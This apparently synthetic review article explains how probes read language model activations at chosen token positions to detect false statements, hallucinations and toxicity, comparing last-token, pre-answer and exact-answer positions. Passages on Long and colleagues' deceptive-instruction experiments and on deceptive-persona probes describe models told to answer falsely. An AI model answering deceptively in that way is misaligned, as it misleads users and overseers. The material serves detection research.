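# Which token positions best reveal falsehood or toxicity in language model activations

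## What a probe reads at a token position

Large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, sometimes produce false or abusive text. One way to catch such output is to check the text, by looking up its claims or asking a second model to judge them. Another is to inspect the model. For every piece of text it reads or writes, a language model computes long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers, and it can often separate true statements from false ones, or harmful text from harmless text, without changing the model.

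The numbers come in separate lists, roughly one per word, and whoever builds a probe must choose which lists to use. This choice can greatly affect how well the probe works. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) argue in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* that detectors of hallucinations (factually wrong statements that a model generates) perform erratically on free-form answers because they read from fixed positions, while the words that reveal a hallucination can appear anywhere.

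### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A token's position is its place in the text. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical mid-sized model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, leaving out some details, as

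h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l. The term f comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. The term a comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Attention consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head computes a weight for every position it may draw on, averages the (transformed) vectors there according to those weights, and passes the result to position i. A head at the word "it", for example, might put most of its weight on the noun that "it" stands for.

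Most studies use "activation" or "hidden state" to mean the running total h(i, l), which is one vector per position and layer. Some studies use a smaller piece. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probe the output of single attention heads before the model adds it to the total.

Models that write from left to right use causal attention, in which a head at position i draws only on positions up to and including i (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). An activation therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. If two texts open with the same five words, their activations over those words are identical, however the texts continue. Only the last position has access to the whole input, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives as the reason to look there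 for any computation that needs all of it. The model also turns the final-layer vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

### The linear probe

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies the activation h by a weight vector w of the same length, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the label y is 1 for false text and 0 for true text, p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is false. Training means choosing w and b on examples with known labels. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which reads the last token of each sentence, generally a punctuation mark, minimises

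−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

over N sentences. The first part grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, with α tuned on separate data. The penalty matters because an activation has thousands of coordinates and a training set often has fewer examples than that, so some combination of coordinates will fit the labels by luck.

A method that needs less compute skips the optimisation and sets w to the difference between the average activation of the true examples and that of the false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found this about as accurate as logistic regression for classifying statements.

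Li and colleagues paired each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with true or false answers, producing 5,918 question-answer pairs. They recorded the attention-head outputs at the last token of each pair, trained one probe per head on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. In LLaMA-7B, the probes for many heads did no better than random guessing (50%), but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

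Most later studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. For example, if two false statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two true ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the false statement scores higher in three of the four false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC needs no cut-off, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect ranking. Studies differ on whether they code "true" or "false" as 1, but this doesn't affect the AUROC as long as the scores flip along with the labels.

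The layer must also be chosen, though the exact choice apparently matters little. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from the middle layers of small models predict truth best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read the last token at ten depths in three models. From three eighths of the way up onward, the AUROC for any one model and concept varied by at most 0.04.

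A high score shows that a probe can extract the label from the activation, but not that the model uses that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational. Causal claims require changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

### One sentence, position by position

The sentence "The capital of France is Berlin, a city with many museums." has about 13 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, so a model with 32 layers computes about 416 activations for it. The table shows how the claim develops over the sentence.

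| Position | Text the activation can depend on | What a probe could detect there |
|---|---|---|
| "France" | The capital of France | No claim yet |
| "is" | The capital of France is | No claim yet, but the model predicts the next word from here |
| "Berlin" | The capital of France is Berlin | A complete false claim |
| "museums" | Everything but the full stop | The earlier falsehood, if the activation still holds it, and a remark that is true of Berlin |
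| "." | The whole sentence | Whatever the model has carried forward |

At "is", the sentence could still end in "Paris". The activation there is identical in the true and false versions, so any probe that reads it will score an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on a test set of such matched pairs. With unmatched sentences, the probe can do better, but only by picking up which subjects tend to have false endings. The method in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) splits "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into a part that cannot yet be true or false ("The city of Riga is in") and the part that makes the claim ("Latvia").

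The vector at "is" still carries information, however. If the model is writing the sentence itself, it produces "Berlin" from that vector. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the activation at the last token of a prompt as the only state from which the next token can come. A probe there might predict that the model is likely to get this question wrong, but it cannot detect which answer the model went on to give. When a model samples its words at random, it may write "Paris" on one run and "Berlin" on the next from the same activation.

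In "The capital of France is Berlin," the falsehood can first register at "Berlin." It takes some layers to appear there, because attention has to combine "capital" and "France" with the new word. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate quickly in the early-middle layers, and later for statements with a more complex structure. The activation also holds a lot besides truth. When they plotted the activations of the final word instead of the full stop, the points sometimes clustered by word, so that true and false statements ending in "China" appeared together.

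By the full stop, the model can attend to the whole statement, but the activation there does not necessarily store all of it. The model is predicting how the next sentence begins, and the error about France may or may not be relevant to that. A probe still returns a score, because its formula gives a number for any vector. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored every token with a probe trained only on last tokens, and it gave confident scores to words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the text had made any claim. In one of their examples, a false statement followed by more text, the score was 0.39 at the full stop, which correctly indicates "false", but 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text, which strongly indicates "true".

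### Four labels that studies mix

What a probe learns depends on its labels, and papers about "truthfulness" or "safety" use at least four.

The simplest target for a probe is the truth of a given text. Marks and Tegmark feed the model short statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and label each one by whether it is correct, regardless of whether the model would have written it. Li and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker, are interested in what models say, but they also train their probes on given text, the ready-made answers in TruthfulQA.

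A second label records whether the model's own answer is wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let the model answer freely and compare its answer with a reference, leaving out refusals. They count every kind of error as a hallucination, including biases and failures of reasoning, so their label covers more than factual falsehood. Niu and colleagues have GPT-4.1 judge correctness.

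Deception requires intent, or something that stands in for it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of texts that differ only in whether the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) sets a deceptive or an honest persona. The probe reads the same wording in both, so any difference in a token's score has to come from the context.

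Toxicity is abusive language, such as insults, threats, or expressions of hatred toward a group. It has no fixed relation to truth, since a slur has no truth value and a threat can be sincere. Some safety probes target a related property, harmful intent, where single words can cause errors. In examples from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), most of the probes compared classified a discussion of in-game strategy as a harmful request because of its vocabulary.

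Which labels apply to the Berlin sentence depends on who wrote it and why. If a user typed it, it is only a false statement. If the model wrote it in reply to a question about France, it is also the model's error. If the model wrote it under instructions to mislead and would otherwise have answered "Paris", it counts as deception. It is not toxic in any of these cases. The label also affects which positions are worth reading. In text supplied to the model, the activation at "is" carries no information about whether the sentence is true, because "Berlin" comes later. When the model is writing the sentence itself, that activation may carry a good deal of information about whether it is about to make a mistake.

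Falsehood can also be confounded with improbability. "Berlin" is false here, and it is also an improbable word after "The capital of France is". Marks and Tegmark found that, in LLaMA-2-70B, truth and the probability of the text correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. A probe trained only on plain statements could therefore seem to detect truth when it is responding to the improbability of the token that makes the claim.

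### One label, many activations

Studies nearly always label a whole statement or response, but each activation belongs to a single token. Niu and colleagues note that a few words, often names, decide whether a sentence is correct, yet the label applies to the entire sequence.

Copying the label onto every token instead turns the Berlin sentence into 13 training examples of falsehood, including "The", "capital" and "of", and the matching "Paris" sentence into 13 examples of truth. The first five activations are identical in both sentences but have opposite labels, so no classifier can separate them. The mislabeling occurs in wrong answers, because "not false" fits every token of a correct answer, while "false" fits only a few tokens of a wrong one, and a smaller share as the answer gets longer. Toxicity can differ from this pattern because the label may not fit any individual token. A slur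 may be toxic by itself, but "I know where your children go to school" is a threat even though none of its words is offensive alone.

So a detector needs a rule for turning many activations into one verdict. It can read a single position, pool all of them (such as by averaging), or learn which ones matter. A suitable rule depends on where the model stores the information, and researchers have started from two different expectations about where that is.

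One view is that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. Orgad and colleagues point to the exact answer tokens, which determine whether the answer is right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise see no reason to rely on the model to move the signal to the end of the sentence.

The other is that the end of the sentence summarises it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues this from causal attention, since the full stop is the first position that can draw on the whole sentence. The best-known evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two worked examples, marked TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they ran the same prompt with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activations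 from that run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. Three groups of activations pushed the verdict towards TRUE. The first was over the city's name. The second was towards the end of the prompt and already encoded the verdict. The third was over the statement's last word and its full stop, and they hypothesised that it stores whether the statement is true. *Truth is Universal* (2024) cites this result as its reason for reading the final token.

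The summary does not appear in every model. Marks and Tegmark note that it depends more on context in the largest LLaMA they tested. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, 2025) trained three models to answer logic puzzles, then set activations to zero either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of twelve layers in GPT-2 Small, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. Zeroing activations is a crude intervention, and logic puzzles are not factual claims, but the results vary too much between models to assume by default that the full stop holds a summary.

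The two expectations also rest on different kinds of text. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the full stop comes immediately after the word that makes the claim, whereas Orgad and colleagues study answers that continue past the claim. If the end summarises the sentence, a probe at the last token should lose little accuracy when "a city with many museums" comes between "Berlin" and the full stop. If the signal stays on a few tokens, that probe should become less accurate as the answer gets longer.

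## Reading one fixed position: before the answer, or at its last token

The simplest rule is to take the activation from the same position in every text, usually the last token. To train the probe, a developer runs the model once over each labelled text, saves the vector at that position in one layer, and fits the probe to the saved vectors. To score a new text, the developer runs the model over it and applies the probe to the vector from the same position and layer.

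Reading one position takes little compute. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per text, while a model with seven billion parameters performs billions for every token. If the model is writing the text itself, it has already computed the vector. Reading one position also avoids copying a text's label to many activations, and nobody has to decide how to combine tokens. However, the probe can work only if the model has moved the relevant information to that position.

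### How the last token became standard

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), an early detector of this kind that later studies have often reused. They argued that to predict what comes after a statement, a model needs to represent whether the statement is true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence is likely to be about this being a past misconception, whereas after the true version it is more likely to be about the other planets. This is a reason to read activations at the end of the statement, where the model makes this prediction.

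The SAPLMA dataset has 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of the topics, the true statements come from tables of facts, and the false ones use the value from a different row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". SAPLMA passes the activation at the final word to a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it isn't a linear probe. Training the network on five topics and testing it on the sixth stops it from scoring well by learning the vocabulary of one topic.

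With LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy was 83% at layer 16 of 32 and 71% at the last layer. Accuracy at layer 16 ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With the older OPT-6.7B, the best average was 71%, at layer 20. Asking OPT directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, gave about 54%.

SAPLMA did worse on text that the model had written. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual sentences, had human judges check them, and tested classifiers trained only on the original dataset. Accuracy was 60% at layer 20 and 64% at layer 28, the best layer. The classifier rated about 70% of the sentences as true, but only 48.6% were. The cut-off of 0.5 was part of the problem. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, about 0.88, accuracy at layer 28 on the remaining sentences was 71%.

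For SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell used only the final word's activations and left the other words to future work. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead describes SAPLMA as averaging the activations of all tokens. Anyone comparing published SAPLMA scores should check which version each study ran.

Li and colleagues applied the last-token rule to question-answer pairs. Their best accuracy, 83.3%, came from a single attention head in LLaMA-7B's 14th layer. This figure is slightly inflated because they picked the best of many heads using the same data that scored them. They then trained a second probe on that head's output, restricted to directions at right angles to the first probe's. It still beat chance, so one head at one token can carry the label in more than one direction.

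In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether one linear probe could detect factual errors across many tasks. They always read the last token, reasoning that it aggregates information from the whole sentence. A probe they trained only on TruthfulQA reached 82% accuracy on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, barely above guessing.

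This failure probably has more to do with the training data than with the position. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model on TruthfulQA, which can change how it moves information between positions, accuracy was 80% on TruthfulQA and 57% elsewhere. Broader training data raised accuracy to about 70% when they collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained on most of the tasks and tested on three others. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance. However, they searched over 1,024 attention heads while keeping the token fixed, so we don't know from their study whether reading a different token would have worked better on new tasks.

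### What a full stop can store

Marks and Tegmark chose their position using the patching test with "Chicago" and "Toronto". They measured how much each swap raised log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). Based on the group of activations around the end of the statement, they decided to read the full stop, at layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B.

They collected the activations for their probes without any worked examples before the statement, so the prompt contained no cue about truth. The probes still worked on subjects very different from those they were trained on. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy.

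Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. They added the probe's direction to the activations over the last word and full stop of false statements, and subtracted it for true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model calls a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it does a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-averages probe trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about as well.

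Two results weaken the conclusion that the model stores truth there. A direction trained only to separate likely from unlikely final words, on text with no truth value, scored 0.70 for turning false into true. The effects were also large in LLaMA-2-70B (0.81 and 0.95) on the same Spanish vocabulary for which patching had shown no summary over the full stop in that model. A model seems able to respond to a truth direction written into a position where it would not have stored a summary itself.

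Work on sentiment also provides evidence that punctuation can collect information. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story ends "John feels very". The model has to retrieve John's attitude from earlier in the text to choose between "excited" and "nervous".

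They patched in the opposite attitude at chosen positions and measured how far the model's preference between the two words fell. They also froze the attention weights so that the model couldn't compensate by drawing on other tokens. Patching both the phrases and their commas reduced the preference by 75%. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas, which express no feeling themselves, reduced it by 37%.

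The effect of patching the full stops, relative to patching the phrases, grew as more text followed them. Tigges and colleagues ended each stated attitude with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with ten extra tokens, 0.92 with 18, and 1.15 with 22.

The same behaviour appeared in real film reviews. The test used only reviews that Pythia classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it only from the commas lowered it to 82%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

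These experiments found the summary at the punctuation that closes a clause, which is the last token only when nothing follows, so they support reading the last token less than is often assumed. In the party stories, the important full stop came directly after the character's attitude, and several more sentences followed. In a paragraph-long answer, the closest equivalent is the full stop of the sentence that makes the claim, and the paragraph's last token may hold something else. The words of the phrase also remained about as important as the comma, so only some of the information passed through the punctuation. Sentiment is also often visible in a single word such as "hates", which makes it more like toxicity than factual truth.

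### Positions before the answer

A probe can also read the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. This takes even less compute, because a system can decline a question or pass it to a person without generating an answer.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compared this position with the end of the answer. Their probes predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question disagree in meaning. To compute it, they sample ten answers and group together those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p(k) is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

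H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of 0. Five for Paris, three for Berlin and two for Rome give about 1.03, using natural logarithms. Kossen and colleagues label each question as high or low in entropy, choosing the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. They then train a linear probe to predict the label from a single activation. Training requires no reference answers, and the trained probe can be used without sampling ten answers.

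Kossen and colleagues' probes read either the last token of the prompt (the "token before generating") or the last token of the answer before the end-of-text marker (the "second-last token"). With short answers, probes at the end of the answer reached AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 across four models and four question sets. Probes at the end of the prompt did slightly worse. Both positions also worked for answers of about 100 characters instead of 15, although the best layer was then more often in the middle of the model. They suggest that the final layers mostly predict the next token, which in a longer answer often has more to do with grammar than with content.

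One of the highest scores, on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, is less impressive because a probe can do well there by recognising the type of question. Many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no, so their answers can't vary much in meaning. More reassuringly, when Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each question from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no such passages.

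All ten answers to a question share one semantic entropy value, which the prompt alone determines, so it is unsurprising that a probe at the end of the prompt predicts it well. The small gap between the two positions therefore doesn't show that the end of an answer adds little information about whether that particular answer is correct. Semantic entropy also misses some errors, since a model that repeats the same misconception ten times has an entropy of 0.

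A probe that reads the position before the answer gives every sampled answer to a question the same score, even if it was trained on correctness labels. If the model answers a question correctly in seven out of ten samples, the probe can at best give all ten a 30% chance of error.

The AUROC can be high despite this. Suppose a model gets the hard half of its questions wrong 90% of the time and the easy half wrong 10% of the time, and a probe gives every hard question the same high score and every easy question the same low score. Then 90% of the wrong answers come from hard questions, and 90% of the correct answers come from easy ones. A random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

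Once the model starts writing, the samples diverge and so do their activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this in a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The baseline predictor, which used surface features of the text and the activation at the end of the prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.709. Adding activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, raised it to 0.758. The gain is modest and uncertain (interval 0.008 to 0.089), but the later activations also carried a signal that differed between two answers to the same question.

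A prompt's length can also reveal its difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks will pass the tests. The number of tokens in the prompt alone predicted this better than chance. The study therefore fits each of the activation's 2,560 coordinates as a linear function of prompt length and trains the probe on the residuals. This removes only linear effects of length, so the study also reports how well length alone predicts success, as a baseline for the probe.

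When the prompt already contains the claim, a probe can read a position that is before the answer but after the claim. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models a factual statement and asked for a one-word reply, "True" or "False". The instructions told the model to assess the statement honestly, to be deceptive and assess it incorrectly, or simply to assess it. The probe read the last token before the reply, by which point the model had processed the whole statement.

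The deceptive instructions had a large effect on some models. On simple affirmative statements, LLaMA-3.1-8B replied correctly 97% of the time under the honest instructions and 10% under the deceptive ones. Mistral-7B still replied correctly 92% of the time when instructed to deceive. Long and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the reply that the instructions called for, with a separate probe for each layer and set of instructions. The probes could predict this reply under all three sets, most accurately around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 21 in Gemma.

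Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the factual signal and that later layers turn it into a false reply, but the probes alone can't establish this. Under the deceptive instructions, the required reply is always the opposite of the truth, so a linear probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. High accuracy is therefore equally consistent with an activation that stores whether the statement is true and with one that stores which word comes next. Applying a probe trained under the honest instructions, unchanged, to activations from the deceptive ones would help distinguish these possibilities. Its scores would stay the same if it tracked the truth and reverse if it tracked the coming reply.

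### How a fixed position fails

The phrase "last token" covers several different positions, and the labels differ as well.

| Study | Position | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Final word of a statement | Whether the statement is true |
| Li and colleagues | Last token of question plus answer | Whether the answer is true |
| Marks and Tegmark | Full stop after a statement | Whether the statement is true |
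| Kossen and colleagues | End of the prompt, or last token of the answer before the end-of-text marker | Whether ten sampled answers disagree |
| Long and colleagues | Last token before a one-word reply | The reply that the instructions call for |
| *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* | Last token of the prompt | Whether the first attempt passes its tests |

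The most common problem is text that continues after the claim. Azaria and Mitchell recorded each statement separately and warned that in a longer response, the activation may reflect both correct and incorrect information. They proposed subtracting the activation at the end of the previous statement from the activation at the end of the current one, during both training and use. Others have moved away from the last token. Orgad and colleagues read the exact answer tokens, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to the assumption that the signal reaches the end at all. To test a probe for this problem, one can score claims alone and then again with a neutral sentence after each. If many scores cross the decision threshold, the probe depends on how the text ends.

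Truncated outputs cause a similar problem. Evaluations usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and an answer that reaches the limit is cut off, perhaps at "the" or halfway through a name. It also has no end-of-text marker, so code that always takes the second-last token will read one token too early. If wrong answers tend to be longer, they get cut off more often, and the probe can inflate its score by detecting unfinished sentences. Its AUROC should then drop when the test includes only complete answers.

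Chat models' prompts contain special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, and the position that Long and colleagues read is often one of these. Because the token is the same in every text, a probe there can't group texts by their final word, as happened with the statements ending in "China". But a probe trained on full stops will receive unfamiliar vectors if someone later applies it to a turn marker, and a new chat format can change which token comes last without anyone noticing. Such a change may shift all the scores in the same direction, which can lower accuracy at the old cut-off while the AUROC stays fairly high, so it helps to check both. SAPLMA showed a similar pattern on OPT's own sentences at layer 28, where the AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64% until Azaria and Mitchell raised the cut-off.

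Complete answers in the same format still differ in length. The last token may directly follow the claim in a five-word answer but come three sentences after it in a fifty-word answer. Reporting AUROC separately for short and long answers shows the effect of this distance, which a single average over the test set hides. The length control from the programming study is also useful here, since answer length can correlate with correctness, as prompt length does.

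### Short statements

These failures matter much less for a single short statement, where recent studies still use the last token. *LUMOS* (2026) applies SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions. It appends each of the four options to the question in turn, reads the final token, and picks the option with the highest score, after choosing the layer on separate data. Because the text ends with the option, the final token is part of the claim being judged. Long and colleagues report that probes trained on simple statements and their negations remained informative on 14 other datasets, including less tidy factual claims and statements joined by "and" or "or".

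It is less certain how far such probes detect truth. *Truth is Universal* notes that SAPLMA's original training data contained only affirmative statements, and Marks and Tegmark cite work in which SAPLMA failed on statements containing "not". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retests the final-token classifier on altered statements, using the layer that worked best on the originals. It concludes that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. A probe at another position could have the same weakness.

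Good results on short statements are also weak evidence for reading the last token in particular. In "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", one of Azaria and Mitchell's examples, the last token belongs to the word that makes the statement true, so a probe could succeed there even if the activation doesn't encode a summary of the sentence.

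## Reading the tokens that state the answer

Models that answer questions freely often keep writing after giving the answer, so the last token is far from it. Orgad and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested whether a probe works better on the tokens of the answer itself, wherever they appear in the response.

### Finding the exact answer

A token belongs to the exact answer if changing it would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In the example about Connecticut's capital, the exact answer includes "Hartford" but not "iconic". The definition requires a question with a right answer, so it has no direct equivalent for toxic text.

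Testing every token this way would be slow, so Orgad and colleagues use the definition only to check by hand that a faster procedure works. If a task allows only a few answers, simple rules find the one the model gave. For open questions, their code searches the response for the reference answer. If the reference answer isn't there, they give the question and response to a helper model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and prompt it to copy out the short answer or reply "NO ANSWER". The copied text must appear word for word in the response, and they run the helper up to five times. They drop any response that yields no valid answer. In a separate test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, each of their four models successfully extracted answers from 95% to 99% of its own responses.

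One weakness is that string matching locates most correct answers, while the helper model locates most wrong ones. If the two methods draw the boundaries differently, for instance because the helper includes a unit after a number, a probe could learn which method found the answer and infer the label from that. Orgad and colleagues chose this mixture to save computation, and note that a model could extract every answer instead. This is less of a concern for tasks with a fixed set of answers, because the same rules can find both right and wrong answers. One such task is to judge whether a sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, reading the exact answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.93 in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

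### Accuracy by position

The study covers Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the latest systems. The ten datasets include trivia, questions that require combining several facts, arithmetic word problems, film roles, film reviews, and sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Most provide 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. The models wrote open-ended answers, always choosing the most probable next token.

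Orgad and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer and token position in Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the end of the question to the end of the response. The AUROC was high immediately after the prompt, fell as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again near the end of the response, but not as high. Middle to later layers usually worked best. The researchers interpret the early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question, which fits the success of semantic entropy probes at the end of the prompt.

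The table gives the AUROC for selected models and datasets, at the best layer for each position. Winobias is one of the pronoun tasks, HotpotQA has the questions that combine facts, and NLI is the task of comparing two sentences.

| Model and dataset | End of prompt | Last token | Last token of exact answer | Token after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
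| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B (base), TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B (base), film roles | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
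| Mistral-7B (base), NLI | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Averaged over all ten datasets, Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 0.77 at the last token, 0.78 at the end of the prompt and 0.87 at the last token of the exact answer. Changing only the position therefore gives a large average gain, but the gain varies widely across datasets. In the base version of Mistral-7B, using the exact answer adds 0.01 on TriviaQA and loses 0.01 on film roles, and the end of the prompt works better for NLI. Reporting the gain against the number of tokens that follow the answer would show how much of this variation comes from the answer's distance from the last token.

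Orgad and colleagues also compared the probes with methods that pool a score over many tokens. These methods pool the model's confidence in the words it wrote, measured either by probabilities or by logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average probability, for example, is

(1/N) Σ P(y_i | Q, y_1, ..., y_(i−1))

for question Q and response tokens y_1 to y_N. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average logit over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.60, and the average over only the answer tokens gave 0.68. Taking the lowest logit instead gave 0.63 and 0.75. Confidence scores therefore also improve when they cover only the answer, although the probe remains ahead at 0.85.

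A trained probe doesn't always outperform token probabilities. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the lowest probability among the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.84 for the probe. On Winobias, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.89 for the probe. None of these baselines averages activations over the whole response, so the comparison doesn't show that reading the exact answer works better than averaging.

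### Choosing between answers to one question

A probe at the exact answer can tell apart different answers to the same question, which a probe at the end of the prompt can't do. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, this gave 71% accuracy on TriviaQA, compared with 67% for the most frequent answer and 63% for the model's default answer. On arithmetic, the figures were 70%, 57% and 55%. Asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe gave the highest score to Blaenavon, the correct answer.

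The result depends on the model here too. With the base version of Mistral-7B, the probe's choices on TriviaQA were correct 62% of the time, slightly less often than the most frequent answer (65%).

### Probes trained on one task often fail on another

For each dataset, Orgad and colleagues took the layer and token position that worked best, trained probes there on the other datasets, and tested them on the original one. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but in most cases the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which needs no training, did about as well, so the AUROCs are not strong evidence of a general truth signal.

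Orgad and colleagues also calculated the AUROCs generously. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a probe's direction might be reversed in a new task. Someone using the detector on a new task would need labelled examples from it to know whether to reverse the scores.

Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two datasets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. Although probes work best at the exact answer in nearly every dataset, a probe trained there on trivia may be little use for arithmetic.

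### Why the peak falls at the end of the answer

Answers often span several tokens. If a model answers that "Frederick Forsyth" wrote a thriller, the activation at "Frederick" can't reflect which surname follows. The last token of the answer is the first position that can reflect the complete answer, and Orgad and colleagues found that it worked better than the first token of the answer or the token just before the answer.

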